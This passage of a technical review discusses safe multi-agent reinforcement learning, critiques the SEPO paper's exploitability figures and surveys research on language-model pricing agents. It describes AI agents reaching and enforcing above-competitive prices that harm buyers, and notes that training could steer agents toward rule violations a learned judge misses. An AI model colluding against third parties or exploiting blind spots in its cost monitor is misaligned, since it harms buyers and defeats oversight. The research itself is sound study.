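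The proof has demanding assumptions. The first policy must already meet the limits, since the theorem covers every step including the start, and the agents need exact advantages for all states and actions. The theorem also permits only tiny steps, because $\nu$ is $4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $A_{\max}$ is the largest cost advantage. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $A_{\max}$ is 1, $\nu$ is 360. An agent with 0.1 of room under its limit and no predicted change in cost can then allow a total divergence of only 0.00028. Raising the chance of a bet from one third to two thirds, as in the earlier example, produces a divergence about 800 times as large.

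The practical version of MACPO uses approximations to allow larger steps, and adds a recovery step that lowers costs when an update breaks a limit. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a later paper on joint constraints, points out that because of these approximations and sampling error, updates to real neural networks don't guarantee safety in every game. Gu and colleagues also built MAPPO-Lagrangian, a simpler method that uses adjustable multipliers and needs less computation. However, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it doesn't guarantee that the agents obey hard limits.

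In tests on simulated robots, with different agents controlling different body parts, both methods brought safety costs to zero or nearly zero, even from unsafe starting policies. Neither earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, the strongest method without safety limits.

These limits apply to average costs, so a limit of 0.1 accidents per journey permits a crash on one journey in ten. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) therefore requires safety in every state. It also looks ahead, because a car speeding towards a wall hasn't crashed yet but may no longer be able to stop. Its algorithm finds states from which the team has a way to stay safe indefinitely, then lets each agent choose only actions that keep the team in such states.

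They prove that this converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the team's reward by changing only its own policy within the permitted actions. The proof assumes a shared reward, exact calculations and an environment with no randomness, so it doesn't cover a game with shuffled cards. The equilibrium may also be poor, as when both hunters in a stag hunt choose hare. The neural-network version replaces the exact set of permitted actions with a multiplier, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

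The assumption of a shared reward fits negotiation worst, because rival agents want different things. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe MARL* covers games in which two players have opposed interests and must satisfy a constraint. Its bound on total violations grows with the square root of the number of games, so the bound on the average violation halves each time the number of games quadruples. The bound also grows with the number of possible states, which for a language model would include every possible conversation. None of these guarantees covers language models that bargain with rivals.

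### Constraints in ordinary language

Every method described so far needs a numerical cost, which is hard to write for a rule such as "yield to vehicles merging from the right". *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) derives the cost from the text of the rule. The agents in its method, SMALL, are ordinary neural-network controllers for robots and vehicles, and language models judge their behavior.

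One language model condenses the rule into a short sentence. A program describes what each agent observes in words, and an encoder turns the rule and the description into lists of numbers that are similar when their meanings are related. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, then decides whether the agent is breaking the rule. The cost for agent $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\hat{c}^i_t = v^i_t \cdot \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance of the rule to the observation}\big)$$

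where $v^i_t$ is 1 if the model finds a violation and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the team's reward minus $\lambda$ times the total predicted cost.

In a navigation task with two simulated four-legged robots, SMALL reduced the violation cost from 22.4 to 5.8 and the reward from 12.5 to 11.6, compared with a baseline that received the text of the rule but no penalty for breaking it. Both parts of the learned penalty were useful. Without the violation judge, the violation cost was 10.8. With only the relevance score, it was 4.8, but the reward fell to 5.1 because the robots avoided anything related to the rule. These results show the benefit of a learned penalty over none, but not how it compares with a carefully written numerical penalty.

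SMALL has no formal guarantee, and its agents still broke rules. Any limit would apply to the predicted cost, so a violation that the judge misses adds nothing to it, and training could steer agents towards such violations. SMALL also judges one observation at a time, and its tests mainly covered hazards and collisions. A rule against collusion would be harder to enforce this way, since a single low bid can be legitimate and collusion may only be visible in a pattern over many rounds.

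### Weighing group welfare without training

A developer can also change an agent's objective after training. In Socially-Weighted Alignment, which Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, propose, the model suggests several actions and a program picks the one with the highest weighted score. If $R_i$ is agent $i$'s own payoff and $W$ is the total payoff of all $n$ agents, the score is

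$$(1-\lambda)\,R_i + \lambda\,\frac{W}{n}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $\lambda = 1$ it cares only about the average.

Mumcu and Yilmaz analyse agents that share a resource, such as a service with a rate limit. Each agent gains 1 for every unit it requests. Once total requests exceed the capacity, each further unit causes damage $\beta$, which the agents share equally. With five agents and $\beta = 1.6$, requesting another unit gains the agent $1 - 1.6/5 = 0.68$ but changes the average payoff by $(1 - 1.6)/5 = -0.12$. The agent stops asking for more when

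$$0.68\,(1-\lambda) - 0.12\,\lambda \le 0$$

which requires $\lambda$ to be at least 0.85. The general threshold is $(n-\beta)/(n-1)$. With the same damage and 100 agents, it rises to 0.994, so in a large population each agent would have to be almost entirely selfless.

In simulations with five small language models, overload fell most sharply near the predicted threshold of 0.85. Raising $\beta$ to 3 lowers the predicted threshold to 0.5, and the one model tested at that setting stopped overloading the resource at about that point. But the program calculated both scores from formulas, and the language models only suggested amounts to request, so the experiment mainly tests the selection rule. The program also rescaled the two scores, which can move the threshold. For example, if the largest allowed request were 10, the threshold would be about 0.77 instead of 0.85.

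The theorem assumes that the agents are identical, use the same weight and know the group's welfare. An agent that sets its own weight to zero still gains by taking more, so a developer who controls only one agent in a market can't rely on the result. The total $W$ also leaves out anyone who isn't one of the agents, such as the buyers in a market.

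## Did agents trained with safety penalties play more safely?

Arumugam and colleagues tested SEPO on two small open-weight models of about 4 billion parameters each, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. They compared three versions of each: the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on games played by rule-based players, and the fine-tuned model after up to 100 steps of SEPO. Each version played 20 episodes against every opponent. An episode lasted six hands in poker and four to eight rounds in the other games.

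The table shows the exploit-pool advantage, which is how much the hostile opponents gained over the model. Lower is better.

| Game | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Negotiation over ten points | Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
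| Negotiation over ten points | Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| Negotiation over items | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
| Negotiation over items | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

SEPO lowered the advantage in five of the ten pairs compared with the base model, left it unchanged in one and raised it in four.

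Arumugam and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning consistently makes models easier to exploit and that SEPO corrects this. But fine-tuning raised the opponent's advantage in five pairs and lowered it in four. The harm was clearest in the negotiations, where both models became easier to exploit. In the simpler negotiation, more than three quarters of the example games came from players who split fairly, compromised or conceded. In poker, where nearly half of the example games came from a near-equilibrium player, fine-tuning helped both models.

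SEPO looks better compared with the fine-tuned models it started from. It lowered the advantage in six pairs, left it equal in two and raised it in two, so the second stage of training probably made the models harder for these opponents to exploit. It's much less clear that the penalties caused the improvement.

### What changed in each game

If the prisoner's dilemma figures depend only on games against always-defect, Qwen cooperated with that opponent in all eight rounds before training, in five after fine-tuning and in two after SEPO. Gemma's 0.625 corresponds to cooperating in one round, as tit-for-tat does, and no player that opens by cooperating can do better.

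Qwen's average payoff against the training partners also rose, from 1.64 to 2.38 per round. The starting payoff is surprisingly low. A model that always cooperates earns 3 per round from tit-for-tat, its more forgiving version and grim trigger, so it would average at least 2.25 against the four partners. Qwen seems to have initially defected against partners that would have cooperated, and cooperated with the one that always defects.

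The largest gain in payoff came in the negotiation over items, where Gemma's average rose from 6.04 to 10.93. Its share of the points also grew, to about 58 of every 100, as the difference between the two players' totals divided by their sum went from −0.04 to +0.17. Hostile opponents' advantage rose from 0.063 against the base model to 6.031 after fine-tuning, the first stage of training. SEPO mostly repaired this damage, reducing the advantage to 0.141, which was still more than twice the base model's figure.

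In poker, Gemma went from losing 0.256 per hand to winning 0.249. Its exploit-pool advantage was already zero after fine-tuning, so SEPO could improve only its payoff. Qwen's exploit-pool advantage fell to zero at step 75 but rose to 0.847 by the end of training, worse than the base model's 0.705. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this collapse to the policy drifting too far from its reference model.

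Qwen also lost 0.267 per hand to its training partners at step 75, whereas the base model had won 0.033. One of the three partners, the near-equilibrium player, is also one of the two hostile opponents. If zero means that neither hostile opponent came out ahead, the other two partners must have won at least 0.40 per hand on average, which would make these supposedly ordinary opponents more dangerous than the hostile ones.

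Twenty episodes provide only 120 hands against each opponent. The result of a hand between two equilibrium players has a standard deviation of about 1.35 chips, which gives a standard error of about 0.12 for one opponent and 0.09 for the average of two. The paper reports a smaller standard error, 0.02–0.05, for its exploit figures. Four of the eight poker results are exactly 0.000, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so the program probably records zero whenever the hostile opponents lose.

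### Refusing deals lowers the score

In the negotiation over ten points, the hostile players always demand 7 or 8. The agent's best reply is to demand the remaining 3 or 2, since a higher demand leaves both sides with nothing. But the opponent then outscores the agent by 4 or 6 points in each deal. An agent that refuses every deal reduces this gap to zero, but neither side earns any points.

Arumugam and colleagues say that the base version of Gemma scored zero because it had worked out the best reply. That doesn't fit their measure, because an agent that gave these opponents what they demanded would score above zero. Qwen's zero after SEPO may likewise mean that it learned to refuse their demands. Refusing could be sensible against an opponent who might back down, but these opponents never change their demands, so an agent that refuses only loses 2 or 3 points per round.

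Arumugam and colleagues emphasise a safety score that combines payoff and penalties in the SEPO objective. This score rose in eight of the ten model-game pairs, the same eight that appear in the main results. The other two are in the appendix because the main results include each model only on the negotiation game that suited it better. The researchers explain that Gemma could not improve on its score of zero in the simpler game, and that Qwen often put its offer in the middle of a long text in the other game. Both explanations may be right, but the researchers chose the pairings after seeing results, so the main results overstate how reliably SEPO works.

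### No model trained on payoff alone

SEPO's second stage adds more training, feedback on payoffs, and penalties together. Isolating the effect of the penalties would require a model trained in the same way but with all the penalty weights set to zero. The paper says that SEPO reaches equilibria "unreachable by reward-only RL", but it doesn't include such a model.

Training on payoff alone could plausibly explain much of the improvement. Average payoff rose in seven of the eight main comparisons. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on economic reward obtained more than twice the reward and surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, and still performed well against hostile negotiators. SEPO's published update may also amount to training on payoff alone,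 because a penalty that is the same for every attempt cancels out.

Selecting checkpoints by their safety scores also biases the comparison in favor of the trained models. For one Qwen run, the appendix lists results at steps 25, 50 and 75 and at the end, and the comparison uses the checkpoint with the highest safety score. If four checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about one standard error too high. The base model doesn't get this advantage because it was measured only once. Using the final checkpoint for Qwen's poker result would change the count to four improvements, one tie and five deteriorations.

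The paper also gives no results for repeated training runs with different random seeds. In each of Piche and colleagues' earlier bargaining games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. A single run could easily have missed that outcome or made it look typical.

The hostile opponents in the evaluation are the same ones that SEPO uses to calculate its penalty. Arumugam and colleagues define a sixth metric, the agent's payoff against a shifted set of opponents, but don't include it in any of their results tables. The opponent pools also overlap, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. When a player who demands 8 is both a training partner and a hostile opponent, conceding to that player raises the payoff term and worsens the exploitability term.

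### Figures that disagree

Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. According to the text, Gemma's safety score in the prisoner's dilemma was negative at every stage, and fine-tuning improved it from −0.297 to −0.048. The adjacent table gives +0.761 for the base model, +0.455 after fine-tuning and +0.772 after SEPO, which would mean that fine-tuning made the model less safe. The same table puts the exploit-pool advantage at 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703 instead of 0.625 throughout. With those figures, fine-tuning would have raised the advantage in six of the ten pairs instead of five.

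In poker, the collusion and externality weights are zero, so the safety score should be the payoff minus 1.5 times the exploit-pool advantage. For Gemma's final version, this formula gives +0.249, but the paper reports −0.379, and rescaling the payoffs can't explain the difference in sign.

According to the abstract, Gemma's positive relative advantage was the only one in any negotiation, but the appendix lists +0.12 for the base version of Qwen in the same game. The main text also gives different training settings from the appendix, with a reply limit of 256 tokens rather than 512 and a drift penalty of 0.01 for most games rather than 0.1. These discrepancies make small differences in the results hard to trust, though they don't show which results are wrong.

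### The best response in the auction

All safety scores in the auction were negative. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to a structural limit. They write that no Nash equilibrium exists against a bidder who always bids high, because the best response requires overbidding.

Against one fixed opponent, the relevant question is what the best response is, not whether there is an equilibrium, and here the best response is easy to find. Each bidder values the item at 2 or 4 with equal probability. The opponent always bids 3, so a bid of 1 or 2 loses and earns nothing. A bid of 3 ties, and the bidder gets half the difference between its value and 3:

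| Own value | Bid 1 or 2 | Bid 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.5 |

The best response to the always-high bidder is to bid low when the agent's value is 2 and to bid 3 when it is 4. This policy never bids more than the item is worth, and it earns an average of 0.25 per round. The always-high bidder averages 0, because it loses as much when its value is 2 as it gains when its value is 4. The policy that maximises the agent's payoff therefore also keeps this opponent from earning more than the agent.

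The auction has an equilibrium too, as Nash's theorem guarantees for any finite game. In one equilibrium, each player bids 1 when their value is 2 and bids 2 when their value is 4. A player with a value of 4 then earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for bidding 3 and 0.75 for bidding 1. A player with a value of 2 earns 0.25 on average, and would earn nothing by bidding 2 and lose money by bidding 3.

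The always-high bidder contributes little to the negative scores. After SEPO, Gemma scored −0.900. The exploitability penalty lowered that score by only $1.2 \times 0.021 \approx 0.025$, and the externality penalty lowered it by another 0.37. If the score follows the published formula, the collusion penalty must have lowered it by 1.25. But the paper describes collusion as a rate, which can't exceed 1, and gives it a weight of 1, so that penalty should be at most 1.

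### Three ways to measure weakness

Testing players against a fixed pool of opponents is the easiest way to look for weaknesses, but it can rank the players in the wrong order. Suppose a pool for rock-paper-scissors contains only an opponent who always plays rock. A player who always plays paper wins every round, while one who picks among the three moves with equal probability breaks even on average. The paper player therefore looks safer, even though scissors would beat it every time and no opponent can exploit the random player.

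The second method is to compute an exact best response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that each player in Kuhn poker has six decision points. With two choices at each, a player who doesn't randomise has only $2^6 = 64$ strategies, and one of them is always a best response. Arumugam and colleagues could have sampled their model many times at each decision point to estimate its action probabilities, then calculated how each of the 64 strategies would do against it in each seat. The model's play may depend on earlier hands, so they would have had to keep the earlier hands in the prompt fixed or repeat the test with different ones.

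In Kuhn poker, a best-response calculation has to account for what each move reveals about the opponent's hidden card, since a bet makes some cards more likely than others. In the survey's experiment, one algorithm instead treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely. Its exploitability stalled at 0.33, while another algorithm, CFR+, got below 0.01 within 340 iterations.

SEPO's poker pool shows what an exact calculation would add. Consider a first player who never opens with a bet, then calls every bet with a queen or king and folds every jack. Its average results per hand, assuming the always-bet player also calls every bet, are:

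| First player | Against the equilibrium player | Against always-bet | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | −1/18 | +1/9 | −1/18 |
| Never opens, always calls with a queen or king | −1/18 | +1/3 | −1/6 |

The flawed policy does as well as perfect play against the first opponent and better against the second. But an opponent who stops bluffing and bets only with a king wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times what it would win against perfect play. Playing against the equilibrium player doesn't reveal the flaw, because that player's bluffs make calling and folding with a queen equally good. The paper's conclusion that both models reached zero exploitability in poker is therefore too strong.

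In bigger games, an agent can lose far more to a best response than to a strong opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained a simple agent on Leduc poker. A near-equilibrium opponent won 0.72 per game against it, but the best responses would have won an average of 2.39. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) found that the second- and third-place programs in that year's computer poker competition were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

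Exploitability can be calculated exactly even in some games with millions of decision situations. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that do this in under two minutes for five such games. (Their figures are half as large as those from the earlier payoff-table formula because they divide the two players' combined gains by two.) Exact calculation isn't feasible for a conversation, which has far too many possible continuations.

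When a best response is too hard to compute, the third method is to freeze the agent and train a new attacker against it, as Piche and colleagues did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attackers won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well in general, and human experts could learn the strategy. KataGo remained vulnerable even after it was trained against the attack.

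A trained attacker gives only a lower limit on exploitability, since a better one may exist. Timbers and colleagues' attackers found 93% of the exploitable value in their Leduc agent, but only 69% in a player who always calls in a larger poker game. A simpler search designed for poker found 99% against that same player. Against a player who moves at random, the trained attacker found 99% and the search found 65%. Using more than one kind of attacker is therefore safer than relying on whichever seems strongest.

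Savcı warns that a passive policy can look robust if the attacker has few chances to score. In his experiments with Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board, attackers instead beat every policy in about 90% of games, so the results didn't distinguish between the training methods.

The test also has to sample the agent's moves the same way they will be sampled in use. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) tested an agent for competitive Pokémon battles, measuring how much a best response could gain per decision within the agent's own model of the game. The gain was 0.0003 when the agent randomised as intended, but 0.097 when it always chose its most probable action. A language model that passes at a temperature of 0.8, the setting in SEPO's evaluation, could become predictable if a company later lowers the temperature.

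In general-sum games, an attacker's gain and the agent's loss can differ, so both are worth reporting. The best response to tit-for-tat over eight rounds is to defect only in the last round, which gives the attacker 2 extra points and leaves the agent with 3 fewer. Piche and colleagues' attackers were rewarded for their own payoff and learned to cooperate with agents trained by Advantage Alignment. Rewarding attackers for the agent's losses instead would test the agent against opponents that try to harm it.

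### An experiment that would isolate the penalties

A fair test would start from one fine-tuned model and train copies of it with the same number of games and updates, changing only the training signal:

1. Payoff against the ordinary partners.
2. The published SEPO update.
3. SEPO with the moves from the hostile games included in the update.
4. Payoff alone, with the hostile opponents added to the ordinary partners.

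The first two versions should perform alike if the shared penalty cancels. Comparing the first and third would show whether penalties that apply to the relevant moves make the model safer. The fourth version would test whether practice against hostile opponents is enough without a penalty. In poker, the third and fourth are equivalent if the proportions match. In negotiation, they conflict when an opponent demands 8 points and leaves the agent 2. An agent rewarded for payoff should accept, while an agent with a large penalty on the gap should refuse.

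If the third version did better than the first, further runs could remove the exploitability, collusion and externality penalties one at a time. *AlphaExploitem* makes this kind of comparison by testing its poker agent against a baseline that is trained the same way but lacks the component that reads the history of past hands. The tests use eight random seeds and opponents that were not used in training.

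Testing an agent against new opponents shows how much of its improvement is specific to the opponents it trained with. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to protect the interests of the person it represents. Training reduced the model's leakage by 43 percentage points against its training opponent and by 38 points against Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not used in training. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to a new opponent, but SEPO's results don't show whether the effect of its penalties would too.

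Experimenters should put equal effort into tuning each version. Rudolph and colleagues ran more than 7,000 training runs and found that specialised methods for hidden-information games did no better than well-tuned general methods, which earlier papers had usually presented as weak baselines. Similarly, a badly tuned payoff-only model could make the penalties look more useful than they are. Experimenters should also fix the final training step in advance, or choose the checkpoint using opponents who don't appear in the final test.

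Poker is the best place to start because an agent's loss to an exact best response can be computed there. SEPO training for Gemma took 13 GPU-hours in poker, so four versions with eight seeds each would take about 416, compared with roughly 116 for the whole original project. The penalties would be worth using if the third version lost less to an exact best response than the first, without giving up much payoff against the ordinary partners. If the fourth version did just as well in the other games, against newly trained attackers, a developer could get the same protection by choosing better training opponents.

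## Do trained agents raise prices together, and what holds the prices up?

A cartel is hard for equilibrium training to remove because a working cartel can be an equilibrium. The sellers all charge more than they would if they competed, and each keeps its price up because the others would punish a cut. If the punishment is severe enough, no seller gains by cutting its price, so exploitability is zero and training that only lowers exploitability would leave the cartel in place. The buyers lose, but exploitability doesn't count their losses because they aren't players in the game.

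### How patient the members must be

Suppose a seller earns $\pi_C$ per round while the cartel holds. A seller that undercuts the others earns $\pi_D$ in that round. Its rivals then cut their prices for good, and everyone earns $\pi_P$ from then on. With a discount factor of $\delta$, staying in the cartel is at least as good as cheating if

$$\frac{\pi_C}{1-\delta} \ \ge\ \pi_D + \frac{\delta\,\pi_P}{1-\delta}$$

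Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \ \ge\ \frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{\pi_D - \pi_P}$$

With profits of 5 for cheating, 3 in the cartel and 1 under punishment, the threshold is $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so the threshold is the same as the earlier one for grim trigger. If the punishment is shorter or milder, firms must be more patient for it to deter cheating, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter a price cut that rivals can't see.

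Much of the research on pricing algorithms uses a game from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). Two firms make slightly different products at a cost of 1 per unit, and each sets a price in every round. Firm 1's share of the customers is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. In the equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. This is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 on each product. If one firm charges 1.93, the other's best undercut is 1.66, which earns 0.412. The threshold is therefore $(0.412 - 0.338)/(0.412 - 0.223)$, or about 0.39.

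*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses the same game with four sellers. A seller that undercuts takes customers from three rivals, which raises the discount factor needed to sustain a cartel to about 0.56. Developers often train with a discount factor of 0.9 or more, so learners are patient enough for a cartel in both versions, but they still have to learn to punish undercutting.

### What reinforcement learning did to prices

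In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models in the two-firm game, mainly Qwen3-0.6B. They repeated some runs with Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters and with Llama 3.2 1B. They used a version of GRPO with groups of eight games, 16 rounds per game and no penalty for drift. They credited each price with the profits from its own round and all later rounds, discounted at 0.9, so a rival's retaliation counted against the price cut that provoked it.

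The learner faced one of three rivals:

- In self-play, the rival was a copy of the learner.
- A tit-for-tat rival opened at the monopoly price, then charged whatever the learner had charged in the previous round.
- A cheating rival charged the monopoly price, but from the third round on it cut this price by 10–25% about half the time. Only a price war stopped it. If the learner answered a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the cut price and the competitive price, the rival stopped cheating for ten rounds.

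Tran and Yu paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows typical prices and profits for Qwen3-0.6B. The last row shows the first of nine runs against the cheating rival.

| Training | Price | Profit (competitive = 1) | Copy's response to a 10% cut | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.60 | 0.13 | None | Yes |
| Self-play | 1.50 | 1.05 | None | No |
| Against tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | None | Yes |
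| Against the cheating rival | 2.00 | 1.49 | Matches it in full | No |

The untrained model charged so much that it lost most of its customers. Self-play lowered its price almost to the competitive level, which helps buyers, so training on task reward did not create a cartel here. Piche and colleagues saw the same drift towards each player's own incentive in their bargaining games, where it hurt both players.

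But the self-play agents had learned to add 0.50 to their cost whatever the rival did, rather than to compute an equilibrium. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, as a change of currency would, the agents still added 0.50, although the equilibrium markup was now 4.73. Their profits fell to about a tenth of the competitive level.

Of the three trained agents in the table, only the two that faced scripted rivals ended up charging more than a monopolist would, and those rivals started at the monopoly price. The experiment therefore shows how a learner responds to a rival that already charges a high price, but not how two learners would reach one. The result also didn't carry over to every model. Qwen3-1.7B kept its price up while it trained against tit-for-tat, but two copies of it undercut each other until their prices fell below the competitive price.

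### The same price for different reasons

Tran and Yu test what holds a price up by copying a running market, including the agents' histories and random seeds. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price for a single round, then let both markets continue. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63. If the other firm charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full.

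A seller that lowers its price after a rival's cut isn't necessarily punishing the rival. In this game, even a seller that cares only about its current profit responds by lowering its price by 29–44% of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore require a larger response than that to count it as punishment, and they also check whether the cut lost money over the following rounds.

By this test, the agents trained against tit-for-tat did not enforce high prices. They did not respond to a 10% price cut, and the cut gained 0.39 of a round's competitive profit. Each agent behaved as if its partner would retaliate, though neither would. In training they had learned that cutting prices against tit-for-tat was unprofitable, but they had never had to respond to a cut because tit-for-tat never cut first.

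The agents trained against the cheating rival had learned to copy its last price, which amounts to tit-for-tat. When they were paired with each other, one agent's 10% price cut was matched in full and the price stayed down, so in the first run the agent that made the cut lost 0.18. Tran and Yu count this as enforcement, even though the agents had only learned to earn as much as they could against a cheating rival.

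This enforcement is weak because a firm that cuts its price loses barely more than it gains, and the loss comes a round later. At a price of 2.00, a 10% cut earns a firm an extra 0.395 times the competitive profit for one round. If the firm then returns to 2.00 while its copy charges 1.80, it loses 0.434. If the two firms keep swapping the low price, the cut loses money only at discount factors above $0.395/0.434 = 0.91$. The pair is not at an equilibrium, since cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the copy matched them. This is partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so both firms do better slightly below it.

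It was also unreliable. Four of the nine runs against the cheating rival produced pairs that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, though only narrowly in two of them. Three runs produced pairs that held a high price, but the cut was still profitable. In the other two, the copies undercut each other until they were in a price war. Other models enforced high prices in three of nine runs. All three runs with PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate the baseline, enforced high prices, though one did not on a repeat test.

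Buyers pay 2.00 in either case, so an externality penalty should treat the two pairs of sellers alike. But the high price is likely to last longer if the sellers punish price cuts, because a seller that tries a lower price then loses money. Without punishment, the first seller to cut its price profits, and sellers could learn this with further training. A regulator who wants lower prices might therefore only need one firm to switch to a better pricing program, unless the sellers punish price cuts, in which case the regulator would have to disrupt the punishment.

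Researchers disagree about which high prices to call collusion. Tran and Yu reserve the word for prices that sellers enforce, so by their definition a high price alone doesn't show collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a broader definition from economics, which covers any above-competitive prices that learning algorithms reach without being designed to.

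A second market in Tran and Yu's paper shows how misleading the outcome alone can be. Traders who know an asset's value place orders, which random orders from other traders partly hide. Large orders move the price against the trader, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. After self-play, Qwen3-0.6B ordered an amount exactly equal to the asset's value. For two such traders, an index that is 0 under competition and 1 for a cartel works out as

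$$4\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{2}}{s}\right)$$

where $s$ measures how much random trading there is. At $s = 2$ the index is 1.17, which looks like a cartel, and at $s = 1$ it is −1.66, which looks like extreme competition. The rule is the same in both. The model also used it when it traded alone, with nobody to collude with.

### The price war that agents did not find

A price war cost the learner 27% of a round's competitive profit, but it stopped the rival's cheating. Over a 16-round game, holding the monopoly price and answering each cheat with a price war would have earned the learner about 5% more than matching the rival. The learner did not find this policy in any of the nine runs.

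GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, and in each run the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. The reward wasn't the obstacle, since a war early in a game would have earned a large positive advantage. Matching the rival's last price was easier for the model to find because that price was in the prompt.

Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the copies learned to wage price wars, and did so in 30–58% of their own responses. In three runs, they did so mostly in situations like those in training, such as early in a game or after a cut from the monopoly price. In the fourth, they punished every cut that Tran and Yu tested. But learning to wage price wars can destroy a cartel as well as protect it. When Tran and Yu forced wars in only three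 responses in a hundred, one run produced copies that drove each other's prices to cost or below in all 40 test games.

Tran and Yu found no sign that larger models explore more before training. Four untrained Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters responded to cheating with a price war twice in 31,543 opportunities. The study didn't cover longer training or the largest current models, which might explore more.

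### The earlier result with Q-learning

Concern about learned collusion predates language models. Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning programs in the pricing game. Without communicating, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished deviations and later returned to the high price.

Other economists have questioned what causes the high prices. According to Lee, two teams showed that too little exploration can produce outcomes that look collusive. A program that stops trying low prices before it has good estimates of what they earn may never discover that undercutting is profitable. Others have traced high prices to the structure of the learning rule, or to programs learning only from the price they charged, not from what other prices would have earned. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) lists several settings in which learning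 programs reached high prices with no threat of punishment. In one of these settings, the effect disappears if the programs experiment often.

Tran and Yu ran their own test on the Q-learners, and each side was right in one market. In the pricing game, a Q-learner responded to a rival's forced price cut by lowering its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the rival's cut lost money. In the trading market, Q-learners closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel, but they did not react to a deviation, and deviating was profitable. Programs trained only on the current round's reward traded even less, though the threat of later punishment could not have deterred them. Trading stayed low because noise sometimes made aggressive orders do badly, and the programs stopped trying them.

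Whether prices rise also depends on the learning algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard algorithms in a market for identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices were at the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, and in 5 of the 7 pairings with it. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed close to the highest allowed. PPO maximises long-run reward, but its prices usually moved towards the competitive level, so maximising long-run reward isn't enough on its own to produce high prices.

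### Prompted models that were never trained on the game

Language models can reach high prices without any training on the market. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents play the two-firm game for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and their own results, and wrote notes to themselves for the next round. One version of the prompt included repeated instructions not to undermine profitability, while the other included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, in 21 runs with each, and profits with the first prompt were close to a monopolist's.

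Fish and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about what held the prices up. First, some of the agents' notes mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. When the researchers inserted a note like this into an agent's memory and reran the next round, the agent set a higher price. Such notes can therefore raise prices, but a seller can fear a price war that its rival would never start, as the agents trained against tit-for-tat did.

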